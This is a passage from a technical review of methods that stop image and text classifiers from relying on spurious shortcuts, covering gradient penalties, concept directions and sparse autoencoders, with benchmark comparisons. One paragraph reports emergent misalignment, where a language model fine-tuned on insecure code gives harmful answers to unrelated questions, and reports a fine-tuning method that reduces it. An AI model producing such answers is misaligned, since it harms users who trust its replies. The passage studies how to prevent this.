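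Two papers from 2026 reduce the computing resources that the same operation needs in other applications. *GradMem* (2026) stores a text in a model's memory by gradient descent. For texts of 1,024 tokens, its custom code cut the time for the backward computation from about 1,000 to 600 milliseconds and peak memory from about 60 to 30 gigabytes.

Givans, Crawshaw and Liu (2026), in *FlashBoB*, extended the block-by-block approach to the second backward pass. For a single attention layer on an 80 GB GPU, standard PyTorch code ran out of memory at 8,192 tokens, while theirs handled 262,144. Across ten complete models, training steps with second derivatives ran 1.6 to 3.8 times as fast as with the fastest exact alternative. Givans and colleagues did not test input-gradient penalties, but a penalty on a transformer's inputs has to differentiate through attention in the same way.

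Harkare and colleagues avoid most of the extra computation by taking the gradient at the last layer, just before the classifier, so that the second derivative involves only the final step of the network. This choice makes the explanation less precise. By the last layer, each token's position also contains information from the rest of the text, so a small score at a hashtag's position doesn't show that the hashtag had no influence.

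### Small gradients and large changes

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change in the input. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* calls it a fundamental objection that a model can satisfy a gradient penalty at the training points and behave in any way elsewhere.

A nonlinear model of the shared example can rely on the spurious feature and still incur almost no penalty. Suppose its score is tanh(5x₂), an S-shaped function of the spurious feature alone. The score is almost exactly 1 at the training point (1, 2) and −1 at (−1, −2), so both predictions are correct. The slope at both points is about 0.00000004, so the penalty is practically zero. Yet the model misclassifies (1, −2) as confidently as it classifies the training points. In Decoy MNIST, the patch has only ten shades in training, so a sufficiently flexible network could in principle be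 flat at each shade and still predict the digit from the patch.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, observed this behaviour in a three-layer network with two input features, one of them irrelevant. Without weight decay, the decision boundary ignored the irrelevant feature close to every training point but curved in between, and strong weight decay straightened it. They also showed a similar result theoretically for Gaussian processes, models whose smoothness is set explicitly. Even if the derivative is zero at every training point, the output can vary with the irrelevant feature unless the model is very smooth.

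Smoothing also flattens the response to relevant features. Heo and colleagues measured this on a version of Decoy MNIST in which half of each image is a decoy. They compared the gradient penalty with a method that trains the model to be correct for a range of decoy values. The typical gradient on the decoy was 0.0023 with the penalty and 6.7 with the other method. But the penalty also suppressed the gradient on the digit, so the decoy's gradient relative to the digit's was higher with the penalty (0.26) than with the other method (0.05).

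Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, found further evidence that smoothing accounts for part of the benefit. On Decoy MNIST, the accuracy of the 2017 method hardly changed with the share of training images that had masks, but dropped quickly when weight decay moved away from its tuned value. They suggest that weight decay may be the main source of the robustness that earlier papers attributed to penalties on explanations, or at least indispensable to it. Weight decay can't fully explain the 2017 results, since Ross and colleagues used the same amount with and without the penalty.

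Ghitu and colleagues' remedy is to penalise the gradient in a region around each training point. Their penalty is the largest masked gradient that occurs when the masked features change by up to ε:

λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖ over all ξ with ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε,

where m is the mask for the example and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. In the model with the S-shaped curve, an ε of 2 would reach from x₂ = 2 to x₂ = 0, where the slope is 5, so the penalty would no longer be negligible. Finding the exact maximum is intractable for neural networks. Ghitu and colleagues approximate it by random sampling, by a gradient-guided search, or by computing an upper bound. The upper bound offers a guarantee, but its accuracy fell rapidly when they changed the size of the network.

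The shape of a network's activation functions, the nonlinear steps between its layers, also matters. With the common ReLU function, the slope can change abruptly next to a training point. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Wang (2024) found that gradient penalties depend critically on smooth activation functions, which modern vision transformers have. On ImageNet, a penalty on the whole gradient achieved more than 90% of the performance of adversarial training, which trains on deliberately altered images. This counters an older belief that gradient penalties are much inferior to adversarial training. But the result concerns changes too small to see, and a patch that turns from white to dark is a much larger change.

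In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) ran the most direct recent test of whether smaller gradients change a model's behaviour. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square, a background that matched the label, or a colour cast over the whole image. One of their training methods penalised gradients outside the clothing, much like the 2017 loss, and another aligned the gradients with the clothing's outline.

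With these methods, the share of the explanation that fell on the clothing rose by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy on images with randomised shortcuts rose by at most 1.6 points, even though Dembinsky and colleagues had chosen λ to maximise it. Training on images with the background removed raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The averages include weak shortcuts that left little to correct, so they understate what a penalty can do in a severe case. Still, the explanations improved far more than the accuracy. The improvement in explanations was clearest with gradient-based explainers, and weaker and less consistent with others such as LIME. A vision transformer showed the same pattern as the convolutional network.

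Dembinsky and colleagues interpret this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. After such training, a clean gradient map is poor evidence that the model has stopped using a shortcut. Accuracy on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label is a better test.

### Masks for pixels and words

Like rankings, masks are hard to specify when people can't interpret individual features, as Ross and colleagues acknowledged. A patch in a known place is easy to mask, but a colour cast affects the same pixels as the object, so a mask over them would also penalise the use of relevant evidence.

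Heo and colleagues say that marking irrelevant regions by hand is laborious, but that software can find a nuisance that is systematic or easy to recognise. Salient ImageNet, for example, used neuron activations to extend human judgements to masks for 52,521 images. According to *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026), vision-language models are rapidly removing the need for people to draw masks.

When masks are generated automatically, their accuracy is more of a concern than their number. Ghitu and colleagues tested their penalty with damaged masks and found that enlarged masks did the most harm, because they covered relevant features. Masks that were too small had little effect. It therefore seems safer to mark too little of a patch than too much.

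If the mask misses an entire shortcut, the penalty can make the model rely more heavily on it. Suppose the mask covers only one spurious feature in the variant of the shared example with three spurious features and a positive point at (1, 2, 2, 2). As λ grows, the masked feature's weight falls to zero, but the weights of the other two rise from 0.15 to 0.22. A positive point on which all three have changed sign still gets a negative score. Ghitu and colleagues name this greater reliance on the remaining shortcuts as a key limitation of learning from masks.

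Text poses a further problem because words don't vary continuously. Ghitu and colleagues adapted the 2017 penalty to BERT, a transformer, by taking the gradient with respect to the embeddings of the spurious words. They added "spielberg" to the start of every favourable film review in the training data and "jonah" to every unfavourable one. In the test reviews, one of the two names appeared at random. Accuracy was 50% (chance level) with ordinary training and 71% with the penalty.

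The remaining errors make sense because replacing one name with another can change the embedding a lot, while a gradient describes only the effect of a small change. When Ghitu and colleagues searched for replacement words that produced large gradients and penalised those gradients too, accuracy rose to 87%. This version needs a list of spurious words to substitute, so it loses one of the original penalty's advantages over counterexamples.

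## Penalties on other explanations and on internal representations

Ross and colleagues penalised input gradients, but the same kind of penalty works with any differentiable explanation. Several methods from 2019 to 2021 penalised other explanations instead, some of which avoid the gradient's flat regions, its sensitivity to units or the need for second derivatives. Later methods correct the network's internal representation directly.

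### Contributions instead of gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, penalise a feature's contribution to the score. They start from integrated gradients, the measure of contribution that Fouladi and Rahmani used for rankings. Its result depends on the reference input. If that is a black image, for instance, black pixels never count as important. Their method, expected gradients, averages over references x′ drawn from the training data:

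φⱼ(x) = E[(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ],

where α is a random number between 0 and 1 that picks a point on the path from x′ to x.

The expected gradients of all features add up to the difference between the score of x and the average score, so a feature that the model relies on still shows up where the score curve is flat. For example, the nonlinear model in the previous section, with the score tanh(5x₂), had almost no gradient at the training point (1, 2), but its expected gradient for the second feature there is 1, which is the entire score.

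A feature's contribution reflects its scale, so the required λ barely depends on the feature's units. In the shared example, the average reference is zero, so the second feature contributes 2w₂ to the score of (1, 2). If the training points are (1, a) and (−1, −a), a penalty of (λ/2)(aw₂)² corrects the test point (1, −a) once λ exceeds 1 − 1/a². This threshold is 0.75 for a = 2 and 0.9975 for a = 20, compared with 3 and 399 for the gradient penalty.

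Integrated gradients take 20 to 300 gradient computations per explanation. Erion and colleagues found that one random reference and one point on the path per example are enough at each training step, because the errors average out over many steps. Their method adds only one gradient computation per step. It works with any differentiable model but needs second derivatives.

*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) presents CDEP, a method that avoids second derivatives by using an explainer called contextual decomposition. The explainer splits each layer's output into a part β that comes from a chosen group of features and a part γ that contains everything else. Both parts come from a forward pass, so ordinary backpropagation can train on them. The penalty is λ|β − t|, where t is the contribution the group should have, usually zero. However, the decomposition needs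 a rule for each type of layer in the network.

In the shared example, β for the second feature is 2w₂. Applied directly to the score, the penalty gives the weights

w₁ = (1 + 4λ)/5 and w₂ = (2 − 2λ)/5

for λ up to 1, and (1, 0) for any larger λ. The squared gradient penalty only shrinks the spurious weight towards zero, whereas this one removes it at λ = 1 and never makes it negative.

Because β can describe a group of features, CDEP can penalise the contribution of individual pixels without penalising combinations of pixels. Rieger and colleagues used this to discourage a network from classifying digits by colour, which a single pixel reveals, instead of by shape, which requires a group of pixels. Each digit had its own colour in training, and the colours were inverted in the test. The penalty raised test accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%, so the network still relied heavily on colour.

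The main application of CDEP was to a collection of 21,654 photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions had a colourful patch next to them, and none of the malignant ones did. Software found the patches by looking for segments whose colour differed from a typical Caucasian skin tone. On images without patches, CDEP raised the F1 score from 0.56 to 0.61. Leaving the patched images out of training gave 0.59, so the penalty itself added little. The test couldn't measure the most dangerous error, which is to call a cancer benign because of a patch, since no malignant lesion had one.

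Rieger and colleagues describe CDEP as often orders of magnitude faster than gradient-based methods. But Erion and colleagues attribute the gap between CDEP and expected gradients to errors in Rieger and colleagues' reimplementation, and report that expected gradients often train faster. CDEP has a clearer advantage when training changes only a network's last layers, because it then needs no gradients for the earlier layers.

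### The plant disease study

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) applies a penalty to a real research problem, detecting Cercospora leaf spot in sugar beet. The dataset contains 2,410 images of leaf discs, 504 from healthy plants and 1,906 from plants inoculated with the fungus. Only about half of the inoculated samples had visible spots. The discs lay on agar, a nutrient gel. A hyperspectral camera recorded many wavelengths between 380 and 1,010 nanometres, and the researchers also made ordinary colour images from three of them. They photographed each disc on up to five consecutive days and put all its images in either the training set or the test set.

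A convolutional network reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 99% on the hyperspectral images, which seemed suspiciously high for a difficult task. The researchers examined the network with Grad-CAM. The last convolutional layer outputs a grid of values for each of many visual patterns. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids together and sets negative values to zero to produce a coarse heatmap. For inoculated samples, the heatmaps highlighted the agar, even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar reflected light differently in the two classes.

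The correction used the 2017 loss but penalised gradients with respect to the output of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. This layer represents larger visual patterns than single pixels, and computing the penalty there takes less computation. A plant biologist judged that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction, so the mask covered everything outside the leaf. The researchers chose λ = 20 by inspecting the resulting explanations.

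After the correction, the hyperspectral network's heatmaps highlighted only leaf tissue, often the diseased spots. Accuracy fell from 99% to 95% on a test set that still contained the shortcut. For a fairer test, the researchers replaced the background of the test images with a uniform value.

| New background | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the old backgrounds | 81% | 87% |
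| Average of the full images | 50% | 82% |

The corrected network did better in both comparisons, but the size of the gain depends on the replacement background. The uncorrected network may have dropped to 50% partly because the second background was unfamiliar, so the gain of 6 percentage points is the safer estimate.

The correction failed on the colour images. The researchers tried values of λ from 0.1 to 1,000, but none made the network ignore the background in every run. A penalty can shift a model to other evidence only if the input contains enough of it, and the researchers point out that the corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths that the colour images lack.

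### Influence functions

Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, argue that an input gradient treats the model as fixed and ignores how training produced it. An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if someone altered a training example. The full formula includes the inverse of the loss's matrix of second derivatives with respect to the parameters. Shao and colleagues replace this inverse with the identity matrix, which leaves

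∇ₓ∇_θ L(x, θ).

The penalty uses a measure of how a change in each input feature would alter the update that the example makes to the parameters θ. It multiplies this measure by the input gradient and the annotation mask, then squares the result. The method requires a model that is differentiable in both its inputs and its parameters.

A drawback of the method is that its penalty can fade as the model becomes confident. In a logistic model, for example, the influence term is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label. Ross and colleagues had chosen log probabilities partly to avoid this.

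In Shao and colleagues' tests, the method needed fewer passes through the data than the gradient penalty, but a run on Decoy MNIST took 9 minutes rather than 7. On colour images of the sugar beet leaves, accuracy with a randomised background rose from 50% to 62%. With the leaf randomised instead, accuracy fell from 70% to 51%, so the background alone had become almost useless to the model.

The result was less clear for photographs of horses and dogs in which a source tag often identified the horses. The correction raised accuracy with the tag randomised from 71% to 84%, so the model had learned more about the animals. But it still scored 76% when everything except the tag region was randomised, compared with 74% before, so it still relied on the tag.

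### Rewarding the right region

HINT, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2019, rewards a network for relying on the region that a person marks as relevant. It needs a differentiable network and a person who knows what a good explanation looks like. Schramowski and colleagues consider it promising for users who are confident about the right reasons. For their own plant images, they thought penalising wrong reasons might be better, because even experts were unsure what a valid explanation should be.

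A variant of the shared example supports this view. Suppose the positive point is (1, 2, 1), where the third feature is also relevant but unmarked, and the negative point is its mirror image. A reward r·w₁ for the first feature removes the spurious weight once r reaches 1, but the weights are then (1, 0, 0), so the unmarked relevant feature also loses its weight. A penalty on the spurious feature's absolute contribution gives (0.5, 0, 0.5) instead. With only the two original features, the reward and the penalty would lead to the same weights, because one feature has to make up for any contribution the other loses.

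### Corrections stated over concepts

Pixel masks can't express a correction about colour, as the colour cast showed. Shao and colleagues give "color is not relevant" as an example of feedback their method can't use.

Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, built CLEVR-Hans, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with several simple objects, to study this problem. In the smaller version, a scene belongs to class 1 if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always grey in the training and validation images, but has a random colour in the test images. Class 2 has a similar shortcut involving the material of a small sphere, and class 3 has none. Each class has 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test images.

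An ordinary convolutional network scored 99.6% on the validation images and 70.3% on the test images. Training it to match masks of the relevant objects improved its heatmaps but raised test accuracy only to 70.8%. The network now relied on the right objects but could still use their colour.

Their alternative splits the model into two modules. The first converts the image into a table with one row per object and columns for properties such as size, shape, material and colour. The second predicts the class from the table. Integrated gradients show which entries drove the prediction, and a person can correct those entries just as they would correct pixels. This design alone raised test accuracy to 81.7%. When the simulated user supplied the true class rules as corrections, accuracy reached 91.3%. On a larger version with seven classes, the corrections raised accuracy from 91.0% to 95.0%.

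One correction can also cover the whole dataset, which saves a lot of annotation but spreads the side effects to every class. Stammer and colleagues penalised any use of the colour grey, whatever the class. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.6%, but average accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The classes are equally large, so accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83% on average. The paper does not discuss this drop.

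The approach requires someone to define the relevant properties beforehand. The researchers trained the first module on scenes from CLEVR, the dataset on which theirs is based, where objects and their properties are labelled, unlike in ordinary photographs.

### Directions inside a network

A network's own activations, the numbers that a layer outputs, can replace a predefined table. If a concept such as a band-aid corresponds to a direction h in activation space, a correction can target this direction wherever the band-aid appears in the image. To find h, a person first labels images by whether they contain the concept. A common choice for h is the weight vector of a linear SVM trained to separate the activations of images with the concept from those without it. Another is the covariance between the activations and the labels.

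Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, compare two ways to use such a direction. One fine-tunes the network with the penalty

λ(∇ₐf(a) · h)²,

where a is the layer's output. This is the 2017 penalty applied to one internal direction. The other way, projection, needs no training. Whenever the network processes an image, it shifts the activations along h, for instance to the average value for images without the artefact.

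They added a different artefact to one class in each of three image datasets:

- a black circle, as from a microscope, in 20% of the melanoma images in a skin dataset;
- a timestamp in 10% of the images with disease in a dataset of the digestive tract;
- extra brightness in 10% of the chest X-rays with an enlarged heart.

The table gives accuracy on test images that all contain the artefact, whatever their class. The researchers did not test masks on the X-rays, because extra brightness has no location.

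| Network | Correction | Skin | Digestive tract | Chest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | none | 25% | 67% | 53% |
| VGG16 | penalty with pixel masks | 73% | 96% | – |
| VGG16 | penalty on a direction | 64% | 95% | 82% |
| ResNet50 | none | 28% | 62% | 44% |
| ResNet50 | penalty with pixel masks | 51% | 82% | – |
| ResNet50 | penalty on a direction | 76% | 96% | 79% |
| Vision transformer | none | 27% | 42% | 25% |
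| Vision transformer | penalty with pixel masks | 59% | 54% | – |
| Vision transformer | penalty on a direction | 31% | 42% | 31% |

The penalty on a direction worked well for the two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, and reduced their accuracy on clean images by at most 3 percentage points. It also handled the brightness artefact, which a mask can't represent. In a fourth dataset of electrocardiograms, the artefact was noise in one channel. The penalty cut the false positive rate for the affected condition from 43% to 9%, and projection cut it to 2%.

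Projection is more likely to remove useful information. With VGG16, it cut accuracy on clean skin images from 85% to 42%. Applying it only to images that met a condition, such as appearing to contain the artefact, kept accuracy at 84%.

In the vision transformers, the penalty reduced measured sensitivity to the chosen direction to 0.00 on all three datasets, but accuracy barely improved. The artefact presumably still influenced the prediction through other directions. In a separate test, a direction in the transformer's last layer identified the brightened X-rays perfectly, but a direction that detects an artefact well isn't necessarily the one the model uses. Like smaller input gradients, lower sensitivity to a direction is weak evidence that the model no longer uses a shortcut.

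### Finding the right direction

The shared example shows how a search for the spurious direction can fail. Suppose someone labels (1, 2) as containing the spurious concept and (−1, −2) as not containing it. Both the SVM and the covariance then give a direction proportional to (1, 2), which mixes the spurious feature with the relevant one. Penalising sensitivity to this direction leaves the weights at (0.2, 0.4) for any λ, because the training constraint already fixes that sensitivity. Separating the two features requires examples in which the concept varies but the label does not. Pahde and colleagues had such examples because most images in the affected classes did not contain the artefact.

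The choice of layer matters too. Pahde and colleagues used directions in VGG16 to rank X-rays by whether they showed a pacemaker. Average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.16 for an early layer and 0.87 for a later one. The best single neuron in the later layer reached only 0.52. A direction is specific to one trained network, so researchers have to find it again for each new model.

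In return, annotation takes much less work. A person only has to say whether an image contains the artefact, and the direction can then help to find more examples or locate the artefact in each image. On the skin images, masks that Pahde and colleagues generated this way gave VGG16 the same 73% accuracy as exact masks, but ResNet50 reached 43%, compared with 51% using exact masks. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* trains vision transformers to match their internal relevance maps to automatically generated masks.

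### Muting units of a sparse autoencoder

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so switching it off can remove relevant information along with the shortcut. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these concepts. It is a small network that converts a layer's activations into a larger set of units, few of which are active at once, and then reconstructs the original activations from those units.

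Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, apply a sparse autoencoder to the layer just before an image classifier's output. They calculate how strongly each autoencoder unit correlates with the shortcut in labelled images and set the most correlated 1% of units to zero. The classifier then receives the reconstructed activations, and its weights do not change.

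One of their tests used skin images in which a coloured bandage appeared with half of the benign lesions but only 0.5% of the malignant ones. They measured worst-group accuracy, which here is the accuracy on malignant lesions with a bandage, a case the earlier CDEP experiment could not test. With 25 labelled images from each of the four combinations of diagnosis and bandage, muting raised a ResNet50's worst-group accuracy from 33.5% to 74.9% and its average accuracy from 71.6% to 83.0%.

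Muting worked almost as well (74.3%) when all the labelled images were benign. This makes sense, since a unit can't correlate with the bandage merely by representing the diagnosis if the diagnosis is always the same. A hospital therefore doesn't have to find rare cancers photographed with a bandage.

The benefit depends on the network. Ahsan and colleagues also tested AlexNet, an older network, on the Waterbirds data, in which the background is the shortcut. With 200 labelled images per group, muting raised worst-group accuracy from 20.2% to 50.3%, compared with 57.0% for retraining the last layer and 72.1% for training on equally large groups. They note that the skin results with ResNet50 hardly changed with the number of labels, which they link to units that clearly encode the bandage. If a network has no units that clearly encode the shortcut, more labels may not help.

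### Ablating concepts while fine-tuning language models

In a language model, the unwanted concept may be a way of behaving rather than a word or a patch in the input. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025) presents a method that blocks such concepts during fine-tuning. It first looks for directions that represent the unwanted concept, for example among the units of a sparse autoencoder. During fine-tuning, it replaces the activations a with

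a − (a · h)h,

where h is the unwanted direction, scaled to length 1. The model then has to learn the task without using that direction. The training data stay the same, and the finished model runs without the ablation.

The paper's main test is on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Ablation made such answers about ten times less frequent without reducing performance on the training task. As in the medical experiments, the result depends on finding directions the model would otherwise use.

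In the shared example, if training removes the second feature from both points, they become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the SVM learns the weights (1, 0). But if gradient descent starts from the weights (0.2, 0.4), it never changes the second weight, because the second feature is always zero. The spurious weight remains when the ablation ends. Ablation during fine-tuning can therefore stop a model from acquiring a shortcut, but removing an existing one requires a penalty, weight decay or permanent ablation.

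## What head-to-head tests found

Teso and Kersting conjectured in 2019 that methods designed for one type of model "may be more effective in practice" than their own counterexamples. They had in mind contrast examples and feature rankings for SVMs, and gradient penalties for differentiable models. To test this fairly, one would train the same model on the same data with each method, then measure accuracy on data where the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

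### Rankings against rationales

The earliest comparison, by Small and colleagues in 2011, did not change the spurious feature. They tested their ranked features against Zaidan and colleagues' contrast examples on the film reviews from 2007, using the same rationales and the same training and testing procedure. Their ranking contained 30 favourable words in three classes of 10 and 45 unfavourable words in three classes of 15. Both methods were more accurate than an ordinary SVM, and the ranked features were the more accurate of the two. Small and colleagues again report the results only as curves.

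The two methods did not start from comparable information. A person had highlighted the rationales, but Small and colleagues simulated an expert's ranking of the words by ordering them by information gain, which measures how much knowing whether a word occurs in a review reduces uncertainty about the review's label. They calculated this from the labels and do not specify whether they left out those of the test reviews. Even if they did, a ranking based on the full training collection would give a classifier trained on only 200 reviews information about many others.

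Information gain is also a poor guide to which features are relevant. In the shared example, each feature determines the label of both training points, so the two features have the same information gain. In the newsgroup posts, the word "Posting" would rank high as a sign of atheism. The clinicians' rankings of features for the medical abstracts are better evidence that experts can provide useful rankings, but Small and colleagues had no rationales for those abstracts, so they could not compare the two methods there.

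Both methods in this comparison are specific to SVMs, so the result says nothing about how either compares with counterexamples.

### Counterexamples against a gradient penalty

Teso and Kersting made a more direct comparison using fashion MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of clothing and accessories in ten classes. They added grey corner patches like those in Decoy MNIST. The patches' shades revealed the label in training but were random in the test. They used the same network settings as Ross and colleagues. For each training image, they either added one, three or five copies with a randomised patch or penalised the gradients on the patch.

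| Correction | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 97.8% | 48.2% |
| one counterexample per image | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| three counterexamples per image | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| five counterexamples per image | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| input gradient penalty | 89.8% | 85.3% |

The first counterexample per image raised test accuracy by 33.9 percentage points, the next two by 3.0 and the last two by 0.7. The penalty was clearly better than one counterexample per image but half a percentage point worse than five. That last gap is too small to show which method is better, because Teso and Kersting report averages without a measure of variation.

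The set-up suited counterexamples because the researchers knew exactly which pixels to alter, and randomising those pixels produced training images much like the test images. A simulated user also corrected every training image, so the test does not show which method works better with only a few corrections.

### Six methods on the same images

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest comparison of these methods. It covers counterexamples, the input gradient penalty, three penalties on other explanations (Grad-CAM, influence functions and CDEP), and HINT, which rewards the model for relying on the relevant region. The researchers trained a small convolutional network on Decoy MNIST and on fashion MNIST with the same kind of patches. For ISIC19, a set of skin images in which some benign lesions have a coloured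 patch beside them, they used a VGG16 network pretrained on ImageNet. Every image with a known shortcut came with a correct mask, and the table gives average test accuracy over five runs.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy fashion MNIST | ISIC19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| without patches in the data | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |
| no correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
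| input gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| influence function penalty | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |

On the digits, every correction recovered most of the lost accuracy. The methods differed more on the fashion images, where the input gradient penalty did as well as training without patches and beat counterexamples by 1.7 points. But the Grad-CAM penalty and CDEP were 9 and 11 points behind counterexamples, and HINT did not help. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that rewarding the relevant region was not enough to overcome the patch. Methods designed for a particular type of model therefore had no general advantage.

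Even the gradient penalty's lead may come from the set-up. On the two patch datasets, Friedrich and colleagues tried penalty strengths from 0.01 to 1,000,000 and kept the value with the highest test accuracy. People correcting real models rarely have a test set without the shortcut to tune on. Counterexamples have no penalty strength to tune, and Friedrich's team added only one per image, although Teso and Kersting had gained several points by adding more.

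Results also depend on how the decoy is built. Heo and colleagues used a version of Decoy MNIST in which the digit and the decoy randomly swap places and the decoy in each test image indicates a wrong digit. They think these differences explain why their results disagree with those in the CDEP paper.

### The wrong-reason score

Accuracy reveals a shortcut only if the test data contradict it. Friedrich and colleagues therefore also calculate a wrong-reason score, which is the share of the spurious region that an explanation highlights. The calculation has four steps:

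1. Set the negative values in the explanation to zero and scale the rest to between 0 and 1.
2. Choose a threshold, for instance the average pixel value over all the explanations for the test set.
3. Count a pixel as highlighted if its value exceeds the threshold.
4. Divide the number of highlighted pixels in the spurious region by the total number of pixels in that region.

If an explanation highlights 4 of the 16 pixels in a patch, the score is 25%. A model that scores zero could still be relying on a different shortcut.

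The table gives the scores in per cent according to input gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME, in that order.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy fashion MNIST | ISIC19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no correction | 23.1 / 38.7 / 59.8 | 25.0 / 34.8 / 57.6 | 33.2 / 35.2 / 63.6 |
| counterexamples | 7.3 / 14.7 / 36.9 | 8.1 / 24.4 / 31.1 | 32.7 / 36.6 / 61.5 |
| input gradient penalty | 0.0 / 13.3 / 32.1 | 0.0 / 24.2 / 27.4 | 16.6 / 27.4 / 58.9 |
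| Grad-CAM penalty | 11.9 / 1.5 / 33.3 | 2.1 / 4.6 / 38.1 | 11.9 / 0.9 / 34.7 |
| influence function penalty | 2.0 / 15.2 / 37.7 | 6.0 / 16.0 / 34.9 | 17.2 / 28.5 / 58.0 |
| CDEP | 15.0 / 27.8 / 37.9 | 15.9 / 39.1 / 40.2 | 25.5 / 5.4 / 67.4 |

The input gradient and Grad-CAM penalties each lowered the score most when it was measured with the explainer they penalise. On Decoy MNIST, the input gradient penalty scored 0.0 when measured with input gradients but 32.1 with LIME. HINT, which is not in the table, also uses Grad-CAM, but its Grad-CAM score on the digits rose from 38.7 to 46.8.

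The shared example shows how one explainer can miss a model's reliance on a spurious feature that another detects. With a penalty strength of 5/3, the gradient penalty gives the weights (0.4, 0.3), so the input gradient is larger for the relevant feature. If the threshold is the average of the two gradient values, only the relevant feature counts as highlighted, and the wrong-reason score is 0. LIME instead measures how the SVM's score changes when a feature is set to zero. For the point (1, 2), the score drops by 0.4 without the relevant feature and by 0.6 without the spurious one, so LIME highlights the spurious feature and the wrong-reason score is 100%. LIME is the better guide here because the SVM still misclassifies the test point (1, −2), giving it a score of −0.2.

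On Decoy MNIST, however, the high LIME score may not mean that the network relied on the patch. The network trained with the gradient penalty classified images with random patches as accurately as a network trained without patches, so it can hardly have depended much on the patch. A LIME score for the network trained without patches would show how much of the 32.1 comes from LIME itself, but Friedrich and colleagues don't report one.

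An explainer can also miss a shortcut. The researchers inspected 200 explanations for each combination of method and explainer and found that different explainers often contradicted one another. In one example from Decoy MNIST, Grad-CAM did not highlight the patch for the uncorrected network, although the patch had lowered that network's accuracy by about 20 points. Enlarging the coarse Grad-CAM maps to image size also blurs the boundary between the patch and its surroundings.

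Penalising several explanations at once reduces the disagreement between explainers but does not remove it. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (explanatory interactive learning), Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) combined the penalties on input gradients, Grad-CAM and influence functions. On Decoy MNIST, the scores fell to 0.0 when measured with input gradients and 3.5 with Grad-CAM, but the LIME score was still 27.9. Accuracy was 98.3%, slightly lower than with the input gradient penalty alone.

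Corrections to the data also depend on the explainer, since someone first has to find the feature. Counterexamples can be used with any explainer, but they don't work equally well with all of them. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) compares explainers by how well feedback on their explanations removes artefacts at the data level, and measures accuracy on test data where the artefact no longer predicts the label. With four established explainers, including Shapley value sampling, the corrected models did no better than the uncorrected one on artefacts spread across the input.

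### Why accuracy did not rise on the skin images

None of the six methods improved accuracy on ISIC19, probably mainly because of the test set. In Decoy MNIST, the test patches often point to the wrong digit, so a model that relies on them makes many errors. In the skin images, patches appear only beside benign lesions, and the main test set excludes images with patches. A model that treats a patch as a sign of a benign lesion must judge these test images by other evidence, so removing the shortcut can do little to improve accuracy. As in the CDEP study, no test image contained both a cancer and a patch, so the tests could not show whether a model would call a cancer benign because of a patch.

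Friedrich and colleagues also tested the models on the same malignant lesions together with benign lesions that had patches. The uncorrected model scored 93.0% on this set and 88.4% on the set without patches, a gap of 4.6 points, which the researchers interpret as evidence that it used the patches to some extent. The gap was larger after training with the gradient penalty (6.1 points) or with counterexamples (5.1 points). Either these models still used the patches, or the benign lesions with patches were easier to classify for some other reason.

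ISIC19 may contain other shortcuts. After the gradient penalty had reduced attention to the patches, the researchers noticed dark corners in some images when they looked at the explanations, so they left the dataset out of their remaining tests.

Friedrich and colleagues conclude from the wrong-reason scores that the corrections still worked on ISIC19. The scores support this for the Grad-CAM penalty, which lowered all three considerably. Counterexamples hardly changed the scores and slightly raised the one computed with Grad-CAM, while CDEP raised the one computed with LIME. The scores therefore provide no evidence that counterexamples reduced reliance on the patches in these images.

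### Incomplete, irrelevant and sparse feedback

Users make mistakes, so Friedrich and colleagues repeated the tests with two types of faulty mask. One covered only half of the patch, which should still help. The other covered a small rectangle at the top or bottom edge of the image that contained neither the patch nor the object, which should make no difference. The table gives the change in test accuracy in percentage points, first for Decoy MNIST and then for decoy fashion MNIST.

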